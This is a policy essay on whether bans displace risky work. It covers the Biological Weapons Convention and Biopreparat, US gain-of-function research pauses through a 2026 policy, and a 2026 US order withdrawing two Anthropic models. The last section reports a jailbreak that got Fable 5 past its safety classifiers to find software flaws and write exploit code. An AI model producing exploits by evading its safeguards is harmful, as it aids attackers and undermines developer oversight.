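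That proposal led to the Biological Weapons Convention. It had no inspectors or other system for checking whether members obeyed it. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American negotiators had insisted on inspections for underground nuclear tests, but the United States had less reason to insist on them for biological weapons, because it had already decided to give up its own whatever the Soviets did.

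### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons for decades when it signed the convention. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, reports that in the mid-1970s the Soviets began building a massive research organisation, Biopreparat, and claimed that its work was civilian. The claim was an effective cover because the convention allows peaceful and defensive research, as it must for civilian scientists to study diseases.

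The National Security Archive calls the Soviet programme "unparalleled in scope and potential lethality". Most estimates put its workforce in the tens of thousands. One factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, was ready to produce tons of anthrax if Moscow gave the order.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Urals city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab* reports that Russian and American researchers later spent two years interviewing survivors and studying health records, and concluded that 68 people had died. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* cites a figure of about 105 from Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later defected. The lower number is more reliable because Alibek was repeating what someone had told him, but it could miss some deaths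 because the authorities hid so much.

The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The first report of an accident appeared six months later in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, which put the deaths in the thousands. American officials suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it. Local pathologists had saved autopsy samples, which later helped foreign experts disprove the meat story, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*.

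Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. In May 1990, the British and American ambassadors protested in Moscow. Hoffman writes that a senior official, Lev Zaikov, then sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a misleading account of the programme. That August, the Soviet foreign minister told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

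Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left even more suspicious. But the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin was president. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak.

### Did the convention displace the work?

Some of this looks like displacement. The Soviet military needed a civilian front because it could no longer develop biological weapons openly under the convention. The Soviets may also have seen an advantage in continuing after the Americans had stopped. *Deception & Misdirection* says they treated the ban as an opportunity.

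But the Soviet programme had been secret before the convention too, and the same government ran it. No American scientists took their work to the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders could not check that the United States had really stopped, so they may have assumed that it was cheating as well. It makes more sense to say that the convention failed to stop an existing programme, and that the need to hide the programme affected how it grew.

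It is harder to say whether the total danger rose. Suppose, for illustration, that the American and Soviet programmes each accounted for half the risk in 1969. Once the Americans stopped, the Soviet programme would have had to become twice as dangerous to bring the total back to its 1969 level. It may well have done so, given the size of Biopreparat. But that counts against the convention only if the Soviet programme would have been smaller or safer without it, and there is no good evidence of that.

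Even if no work moved elsewhere, the remaining work was done by less accountable actors on average. The American programme had faced hostile questions in Congress, unlike the Soviet one. Something similar happened to reactor construction after Chernobyl.

Secrecy made the work more dangerous. People in Sverdlovsk could not campaign against a laboratory they didn't know was making weapons, and doctors elsewhere found it harder to learn from the outbreak. Even the Soviet Foreign Ministry could not get more disclosed. In January 1990 it suggested telling the West a little more about Sverdlovsk, but it backed down when the defence minister objected. Yeltsin ordered the programme to close, but the military concealed what was left of it from civilian leaders.

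### How easily outsiders could catch a breach

Large nuclear tests are hard to hide, even underground. When North Korea exploded its biggest bomb in September 2017, agencies in Russia, the United States, China, South Korea and Sweden recorded it, as did an international monitoring centre in Vienna. The Vienna centre narrowed the location to 109 square kilometres, even though North Korea gives it no data and some of the centre's stations were not yet operating. The radioactive gas it found in the air was inconclusive evidence, but nobody seriously doubted that the explosion was a nuclear test.

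Burr and Montford wrote in 2003 that monitors were very likely to detect any test above 1 kiloton. Smaller tests could escape notice, and some larger ones may be hard to attribute. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* describes strong evidence that Israel tested a bomb in the atmosphere in 1979 with South Africa's help, but no government has officially confirmed it.

Biological weapons work gave outsiders far less to detect than nuclear tests did. A laboratory studying a disease for a vaccine can look much like one studying it for a weapon, and neither emits a signal that distant instruments can detect. Biopreparat operated for about 15 years before Pasechnik revealed how large it was. The visits in 1991 suggest that inspectors would have made the programme harder to hide, but the Soviets had time to prepare for those visits and still denied everything. A secret AI project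 could pose a similar problem, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its computers are doing.

Monitoring isn't enough by itself, either. The French and Chinese tests were public knowledge, but those countries had never agreed to stop. The 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests still isn't in force because it lacks nine of the ratifications it needs, including that of Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, no country except North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

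A government that catches another cheating may also have reasons to keep quiet. President Bush did not mention biological weapons when he met Gorbachev in December 1989, although Pasechnik had already revealed the Soviet programme to the British, who shared the information with the Americans. The Berlin Wall had just fallen, and the two leaders had Germany's future to discuss.

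## Gain-of-function research: pauses from 2012 to the 2026 US policy

The Biological Weapons Convention left ordinary disease research legal. In some of that research, scientists deliberately make pathogens more dangerous to learn which natural strains could cause a pandemic. Critics fear that a laboratory accident could start one.

Researchers and the US government have halted or restricted gain-of-function research several times since 2012. The field is a good case for studying displacement because many countries have virology laboratories, and a virologist can change employers or funders far more easily than a power company can move a reactor.

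### What the term covers

"Gain of function" means any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress. Such mutations often happen in nature, and scientists also cause them for many purposes that raise no concern.

*Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023) estimated that researchers published about 7,000 papers between 2000 and mid-2022 on experiments that made a pathogen stronger or weaker. About 29% of the papers reported both effects, and researchers often can't predict which effect an experiment will have. Roughly a quarter of the papers were about vaccines. In a sample checked by hand, fewer than 1% involved pathogens that need the highest level of containment.

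The worry about pandemics applies to a much narrower class of experiments, those likely to produce a pathogen that spreads uncontrollably among people and makes many of them seriously ill. US officials have given these enhanced pandemic pathogens at least three names since 2012. Epstein (2025) reviewed each policy up to 2024 in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* and found that the ambiguity of the term "gain of function" had complicated the debate for a decade.

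### The researchers' own moratorium

In late 2011, a US government advisory board on biosecurity reviewed two unpublished studies of H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. Two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a model for flu in humans.

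The board asked the journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. But in March 2012 it voted to back full publication of revised versions of both papers, unanimously for one and 12 to 6 for the other.

By then the researchers had already stopped. In January 2012, the scientists who led the two studies and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium on experiments that would make H5N1 more transmissible among mammals. They also agreed not to experiment with the live strains that could already spread between ferrets. Amid intense public argument, they extended the moratorium by several months, and they ended it a year after it began.

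This moratorium had no legal force and applied only to H5N1 research by the people who signed it. But the signatories included the leaders of both teams, so it stopped the people best able to continue the work. They had good reason to cooperate, since governments might otherwise have imposed stricter limits.

The halt gave NIH time to write rules. From February 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, had to review proposals for this kind of H5N1 research before NIH could fund them. Each proposal had to meet seven conditions. Epstein thinks the most important was that the virus could also arise through natural evolution, which he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never appear in nature, studying it offers little protection, and the laboratory becomes the most likely source of an outbreak. HHS extended the rules to H7N9, another bird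 flu, in August 2013, after people in China died of it.

### The 2014 funding pause

In 2014, some of the best US government laboratories reported accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated, found vials of smallpox virus that should have been gone 35 years earlier, and contaminated a mild bird flu with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an enhanced pathogen, but they showed that even well-equipped laboratories made basic mistakes. Some scientists then called for a halt to the riskiest experiments until someone had properly assessed them. Another group, which included the leaders of the two ferret studies, replied that researchers could do the work safely.

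On 17 October 2014, the White House announced a pause in new U.S. government funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, tests on naturally occurring viruses could continue unless the tests were likely to have the same effect. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

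The pause was partly voluntary even for federally funded work. HHS said it had stopped work under existing contracts but was only asking researchers with existing grants to pause.

The Congressional Research Service reports that an institute within NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects and contracts it thought the pause covered. According to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, NIH director Francis Collins later told the New York Times that the pause had affected 21 projects, 10 of which had received exceptions.

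Some of the early orders stopped work that NIH's notice was not meant to cover. KCUR (2014) reported that Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, had received an order to stop projects that included monitoring flu viruses already in circulation. An official pointed out that waivers were available, so some of the ten exceptions may have corrected such mistakes.

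The pause applied to every federal agency, so researchers couldn't take a project that NIH rejected to another agency such as the Defense Department. It didn't apply to research funded by companies, charities or foreign governments.

### Four reviews in seven years

The pause was supposed to last until the government had a better policy. Developing one took more than three years and involved two international meetings, a commissioned study of risks and benefits, and a report from the biosecurity board. In January 2017, the White House told agencies what kind of review they needed before they could fund this research again. HHS adopted a review process in December 2017 and lifted the pause for its own grants. No other agency did, so the pause technically continued for the rest of the government, but HHS is the only agency that has reported funding this kind of work.

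The new framework covered experiments likely to turn any pathogen, not just three kinds of virus, into an enhanced pandemic pathogen. HHS would weigh the risks and benefits of each experiment and check for safer ways to answer the same question. But the framework exempted disease surveillance and vaccine production, even if they created a dangerous strain.

HHS reviewed only four proposals under this framework. Two were projects that the 2014 pause had frozen, and HHS approved them in a modified form with lower risks and greater benefits. It received the third in 2019 and funded only the parts that didn't involve enhanced pandemic pathogens. It rejected the fourth, from 2024.

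Epstein writes that the low number surprised people who had worked on the policy. It also doesn't fit a survey by Gillum and colleagues, who asked biosafety professionals whether their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Of the 361 who answered, 63 said yes. Several may have worked at the same institution, and some probably misunderstood the definition. If that doesn't explain the discrepancy, most of this research was escaping review without leaving the country or even changing funder.

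Outsiders couldn't easily check which explanation was right. HHS didn't publish its assessments or say how many researchers withdrew proposals after learning they needed review. A web page that once listed approved projects is no longer active.

### From review to prohibition

The Covid-19 pandemic made these rules a political issue again. In December 2022, Congress gave the White House legal authority to set a binding policy for all federally funded research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Congress could have included privately funded research but chose not to.

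The Biden administration published its policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. It covered somewhat less dangerous pathogens than the 2017 framework did and ended the automatic exemptions for surveillance and vaccines. In an emergency, an agency head could suspend the review requirement for 180 days at a time. Epstein considers the policy an improvement in most ways but criticises it for dropping the "No Blue Sky" principle. Without it, a researcher could argue that basic knowledge from an invented pathogen might one day be useful enough to justify any risk.

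In May 2025, the month the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and called for a tougher policy. NIH implemented the order with notices on 7 May and 18 June, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Like the earlier restrictions, the suspension didn't cover work paid for entirely with private or foreign money.

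*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the US government paused 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody studies without a direct link to a pathogen also stopped. The 2025 suspension affected almost twice as many projects as the 2014 pause, but many of the additional projects had little to do with pandemics.

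The replacement policy, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, or recreating an extinct one. It also rules out mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. The policy treats research in four ways:

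| Type of life sciences research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Research likely to produce one of the seven outcomes, with potentially serious consequences for society | Prohibited |
| Research that might produce one of them | Allowed if an independent body finds that it isn't in the prohibited class |
| Any research in a "country of concern", or abroad by an institution or person on a US list | Prohibited |
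| Other potentially threatening research in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after a check on the threat and the institution's safeguards |

A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. Officials can request a faster review for work that is critical to national security, but the policy has no general exemption for military or secret research. It does not restrict purely computational work unless the work involves a listed foreign country, institution or person.

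Despite its title, the policy doesn't make the research illegal. It says that stopping all such research would require a new law. Florida went further in 2023 by banning gain-of-function research in the state.

### Whether the 2026 policy has taken effect

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported in July that the government planned to implement the policy in mid-November. CIDRAP is an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. The date appears to come from the policy's 120-day deadline, 17 November, for funding agencies to issue guidance to research institutions. But another passage allows 180 days, or until mid-January 2027, and the policy doesn't set a single date for everything to take effect.

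The new system probably wasn't fully working by late November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still listed the policy under future changes and showed no implementing guidance from NIH. The page included other NIH notices from as late as 16 November, so it had been updated recently.

Under the policy, the 2025 suspension stays in force during the delay, until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the independent review body. The suspension began as a temporary measure but has now lasted about a year and a half, and projects that the new rules might allow are still waiting.

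### American money in Wuhan

The most disputed case of US funding for coronavirus research abroad involves EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied how diseases spread from animals to people. In 2014, NIH gave it a grant for a project called "Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence". Part of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, where scientists created hybrid bat coronaviruses and tested whether the viruses could infect human cells.

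NIH had to decide whether the funding pause covered these experiments. In 2016, the grant's managers referred the experiments to an internal committee, which allowed them despite concerns, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has pressed for investigations of this research. NIH added the condition that the Wuhan laboratory must stop, and NIH must be notified, if a hybrid virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original.

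NIH later decided the 2017 framework didn't cover the work either, and renewed the grant with the same condition. Defenders of the decisions say the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiments didn't make it more transmissible. Critics say the pause should have stopped the experiments. Epstein thinks NIH was within its rights, because the wording left so much to the agency's judgement.

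The vague wording also caused a dispute in the Senate in July 2021. Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, the director of the NIH institute responsible, denied it. Paul meant any research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only research that needed the special federal review.

Under the grant's condition, NIH relied heavily on EcoHealth and its Chinese partner to report their own results. HHS's inspector general found in January 2023 that NIH hadn't monitored its grants to EcoHealth effectively, and that EcoHealth had filed one progress report almost two years late. The Wuhan institute failed to provide laboratory records NIH had requested. In January 2025, HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

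These failures are good evidence that a funder can lose track of risky work in another country, but not that the pause sent the work there. The grant began in June 2014, four months before the pause. Epstein describes the pause as already in effect when NIH first issued the grant, but that doesn't match the start date. The project was about bat viruses in China, which was an obvious scientific reason to work with a Chinese laboratory.

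Moving the experiments to Wuhan wouldn't have avoided the pause, because the pause applied to NIH's money wherever researchers spent it. EcoHealth could continue because NIH decided that the experiments fell outside the pause's definition. The same decision would have allowed them in the United States.

NIH says that the viruses in this project were too different genetically to have become the one that causes Covid-19, but whether the pandemic began with another laboratory accident or with an infected animal remains unresolved. In December 2024, the majority on a House of Representatives subcommittee concluded that a laboratory or research accident was likely, while the minority considered both explanations plausible. Even proof of a laboratory accident in Wuhan wouldn't show that American restrictions had caused it.

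### Looking for work that moved

The Congressional Research Service warned in a 2025 briefing that cutting off federal money could encourage researchers to move to countries with fewer restrictions or to private institutions. The prediction is reasonable, but the briefing gives no examples of anyone who moved after 2014.

Publication counts haven't settled whether the pause pushed research elsewhere. Schuerger and colleagues found that researchers at US institutions contributed to about 53% of the papers in their study, and researchers at Chinese institutions to about 21%. But these totals span more than 20 years, so they can't show whether China's share rose after the pause. Even a rise would be hard to interpret, because Chinese science was growing quickly in most fields. The study also included research on all pathogens, though the pause didn't affect most of them, and excluded companies'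 unpublished work.

Two of the 21 projects frozen in 2014 came back to HHS for review in 2018, which suggests that at least some researchers waited for the rules to change instead of leaving. Ten others got exceptions and could continue with the same funder. Nobody appears to have published a full account of the remaining projects, which the researchers may have abandoned, redesigned or taken elsewhere. With so few projects, someone could trace what each team did next, and that would tell us more than another count of papers.

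These numbers are enough for a rough version of the *s* × *k* test. Suppose all 21 projects were equally risky. If the 10 with exceptions continued unchanged and 3 of the other 11 moved abroad, those 3 would have had to become almost four times as risky to cancel out the benefit of stopping the rest. That could happen if they moved to a badly run laboratory, but it's unlikely if they moved to a good one in a country like the Netherlands or Japan. The calculation is less reassuring if one project was far more dangerous than the others, since one escaped virus could be enough to start a pandemic.

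Research could also move to private funding. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in a 2023 study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. That figure describes where research was already taking place, and most of that research has nothing to do with enhanced pandemic pathogens. Still, it shows that a restriction on federal grants leaves out many laboratories.

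Some rules still apply to private laboratories. Anyone in the United States who possesses certain especially dangerous pathogens must register with the government and have a safety and security plan, whoever pays for the research. In 2023, 226 organisations were on the register. But nobody has to decide whether a privately funded experiment that could cause a pandemic is worth the risk, which is the main purpose of the federal reviews.

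There is a little evidence that research moved to safer questions. When HHS reviewed the two frozen projects, it required changes that reduced the risks, and in 2019 it funded only the safer parts of another. These changes came from a review that let researchers keep part of their funding. A complete ban gives them less reason to redesign a project than to drop it or find another funder.

Older security rules show a different cost. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened its controls on dangerous pathogens. Dias and colleagues, whose work *Pathogen Security* summarises, compared research before and after the rules changed in 2002:

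| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered by the rules) | 26 | 17 |

The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola still rose because the government was spending much more on research into both. So stricter rules didn't drive the field out of the country, at least while there was plenty of money. The rules may have made research less efficient, since output per dollar fell more for the two regulated pathogens than for *Klebsiella*. But the larger drop could also have had other causes. A sudden increase in funding can go to new buildings and inexperienced teams, so papers may take years to appear, and the kinds of research may have changed too.

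### What the research is worth

Virologists who support gain-of-function research say it lets them prepare for threats before they appear. If they know which mutations help a bird flu spread among mammals, they can look for those mutations in wild viruses and decide which vaccines to develop and stockpile. They argue that only these experiments can prove that a natural virus could become a pandemic threat, while other methods can only suggest it.

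Many critics of the 2026 policy think it will leave the United States less prepared for outbreaks. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the policy's broad definitions would obstruct work on current diseases as well as future outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports similar warnings from infectious-disease experts.

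Scientists also fear a chilling effect, in which researchers avoid legal projects because they aren't sure what the rules allow. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters that the 2026 policy was meant to have this effect on all infectious-disease research. The five-year funding penalty gives universities a strong reason to be cautious. Researchers surveyed by Schuerger and colleagues complained of uninformed regulators and polarised bureaucracies, but these complaints are better evidence of frustration than of how many experiments they gave up.

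Critics of the research think its benefits are small compared with the risk of a man-made pandemic. They say that it hasn't led to vaccines or drugs, and that computer models, weakened viruses and broader vaccines could provide much of the same protection more safely.

Some of the publication data supports them. Schuerger and colleagues found that 35% of papers that only weakened a pathogen involved vaccine development, compared with 13% of those that only strengthened one. But they counted a paper only if it explicitly developed or tested a vaccine, so they would have missed basic research that later helped vaccine development. Their data is also of little use for judging the value of the few experiments that could produce a pandemic pathogen.

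Nobody can reliably calculate the risks either. The United States has no single database of laboratory accidents, and many institutions don't have to report theirs to anyone outside. Supporters can therefore point to the lack of a known disaster, while critics reply that too few people are tracking accidents.

The critics also have a good case that the old rules were too weak. Researchers and their funders had to recognise risky projects themselves, and only four projects reached HHS's special review in seven years. The 2026 policy is meant to fix this by sending borderline cases to a single independent body. Each year, that body can also check up to a quarter of the projects that researchers have declared harmless.

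SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) says that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will confuse researchers. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist and longtime advocate of stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out to be either too lax or too strict. An experiment counts as dangerous only if it could have serious consequences for society, and reviewers are asked in a footnote to weigh those consequences against possible medical benefits. How much research is allowed could therefore depend on how strict the reviewer is.

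The suspension of the tuberculosis projects is the clearest sign of overcorrection so far. The disease kills more than a million people a year, and a drug-resistant strain in a laboratory is unlikely to cause the kind of sudden pandemic the policy is meant to prevent. The government could have reviewed those projects while they continued and suspended only the most dangerous work. The harm from the delay is hard to estimate because most research projects don't lead to a new treatment even when completed.

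### Foreign and private laboratories under the 2026 policy

The 2026 policy is stricter about research abroad than about research in the US. American researchers can get federal money for most life sciences research, but the policy prohibits federal funding for any life sciences research in a country of concern, even if it is harmless. Huxiu reports that China is one of these countries. That would affect a lot of ordinary science. Schuerger and colleagues found that American researchers who worked with a foreign institution on these studies most often chose a Chinese one.

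An agency must check potentially threatening projects in other countries and judge whether the laboratory meets American standards. Researchers have to name their foreign collaborators and tell the agency if the team changes. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as a way to protect American lives and national security.

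These rules would prevent another grant like EcoHealth's, so American taxpayers would no longer pay for risky experiments that their government can't properly supervise. They wouldn't stop China or any other country from funding the same experiments. The United States would also lose the right to attach conditions to the work and ask for reports. Judging by what happened in Wuhan, that right wasn't very useful, but ending a better-run partnership with a more open laboratory could be a real loss.

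The policy encourages other countries to stop dangerous gain-of-function research too, but it doesn't offer them a treaty or an inspection system. An American virologist could still move to a foreign university and do the work with local funding.

Moving research to a private funder at home would be harder to hide from officials. Universities and companies that receive any federal money for life sciences must report to their main funding agency every year on dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research that others fund. The government may treat these reports as confidential business information, so the public might never see them.

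A company that takes no federal money doesn't have to report anything under the policy. The government "strongly" encourages it to follow similar procedures and warns that refusing could count against it if it applies for a federal grant or contract.

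## The June 2026 order that withdrew two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, five weeks before the US government published its new policy on pathogen research, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for customers everywhere. The public got Fable 5 back 19 days later.

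Officials issued the order because they feared what someone might do with the models, not in response to a disaster. Anthropic said nobody had shown it a case of real harm. The order restricted access to the models rather than their development, and it wasn't strictly a ban, because Anthropic could apply for a licence. But it is a rare example of a government suddenly withdrawing frontier AI. The research firm Gartner, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), said no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

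### A jailbreak and a letter

Anthropic had released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public, and used classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor requests and answers) to block dangerous uses.

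Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration says Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic didn't take it seriously enough, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

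In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick demanded a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times (2026). In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who isn't a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore applied to foreign persons living in the United States, including any who worked for Anthropic.

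The order arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models. Its other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, the strongest of them.

Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. But the letter gave no details, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials described the jailbreak only verbally. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agency had done a review and that the law didn't require one. Some people suspected a political motive because the Pentagon had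 already blacklisted Anthropic.

The legal basis was doubtful too. Export rules usually apply when someone hands over technology, such as a program's source code, but a person using Fable 5 online sees only its answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 that remote access to software isn't an export. The government could argue that foreign laboratories might use a model's answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program doesn't count as an export under the rules, even though an expert might be able to reconstruct its source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

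### Getting the models back

After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 from 26 June. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models and to set aside staff and compute for government testing.

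But weaker models could already do what had alarmed officials. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Eight models, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Bailey says in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026) that some of these weaker models had been public since October 2025, and complains that the government couldn't tell a new danger from an old one.

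Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. Still, anyone with Amazon's report could repeat these tests, and Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre considered the safeguards extremely strong.

A better defence of the order is that a small flaw in the safeguards might have been a sign of larger ones. If someone had found a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards, the public would have had access to a model close to Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find one eventually. However, the new classifier dealt mainly with the technique Amazon had reported, so most of that danger remained when Fable 5 came back. The government could have set a deadline for the same repair and left the model online, which makes the order look like an overcorrection, though perhaps not a very harmful one.

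### Where the users went

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. Anthropic's coding tool can label each proposed change with the model that helped write it. While Fable 5 was available, it helped with 82% of the developers' labelled changes. During the suspension, about 75% were labelled with Opus 4.8, so most of the work stayed with Anthropic.

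The developers didn't slow down, either. They proposed an average of 4.8 changes a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. After Fable 5 returned, only 27% of their labelled changes were labelled as made with it. One reason may be that many subscribers had to pay extra for Fable 5 after 7 July. The labels appear only on work done with Anthropic's models, so a developer who switched completely to a competitor would not be counted in these percentages.

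Other data does include competitors. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models and counts the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) gives each supplier's share of that traffic in June, and adding up the Chinese suppliers gives these totals:

| Supplier | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
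| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (China) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent (China) | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese suppliers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |
| Google and OpenAI | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Z.ai's new model, GLM-5.2, took Anthropic's share. Some users probably did switch, but the combined share of the five Chinese suppliers fell slightly, so Z.ai seems to have taken most of its new share from other Chinese companies. The Z.ai figures also appear to leave out an older model that had about 2% of traffic in early June, so the company's real gain was smaller. Total traffic was also growing quickly. Anthropic handled around 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, less than in Fable 5's launch week but over 20% more than in the week before the launch.

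Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, became much more popular that spring. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that their share of tokens on the company's routing service rose from 11% in April to 29% in June. Most of that was DeepSeek, which was already popular before the order. Open-weight models accounted for under 4% of spending, while Anthropic had 61%, down from 65% in May but about the same as in April. GLM-5.2 cost around a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, so it would probably have attracted customers even without the order.

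The change was smaller among ordinary businesses. Among firms that spend money on AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited by Fortune (2026). Neither Ramp's data nor Vercel's monthly data can separate the effect of the order from the effect of cheaper, better models.

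### The argument about unreliable suppliers

Many critics worried more about the long term. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that businesses around the world build on American models. If Washington can withdraw a model overnight, depending on American AI becomes a risk, and customers have good reason to find another supplier. The most readily available alternatives are often Chinese open-weight models, which no government can switch off remotely.

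Graylin and Rosenwasser regard three announcements as responses to the order. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after it, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model soon afterwards, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a product free from "the risk of export controls". The order may have influenced the timing and marketing of these announcements. But a competitive model can't be trained in a day, so Z.ai must have done nearly all the work on GLM-5.2 before the order, and its launch isn't evidence that the order moved development to China.

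Allied governments were annoyed. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and public bodies in their countries had lost access without warning or contractual compensation. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, called the cutoff another wake-up call. But the EU had already launched a plan to depend less on foreign technology, so the order strengthened an existing policy.

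Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the episode with Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance in 2013. Kerry was acting commerce secretary at the time and saw foreign customers start looking for alternatives to American technology. The distrust lasted for years, and Europe's top court later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. If Kerry is right, most of the damage from the 2026 order could take years to appear, and usage figures from June would not show it.

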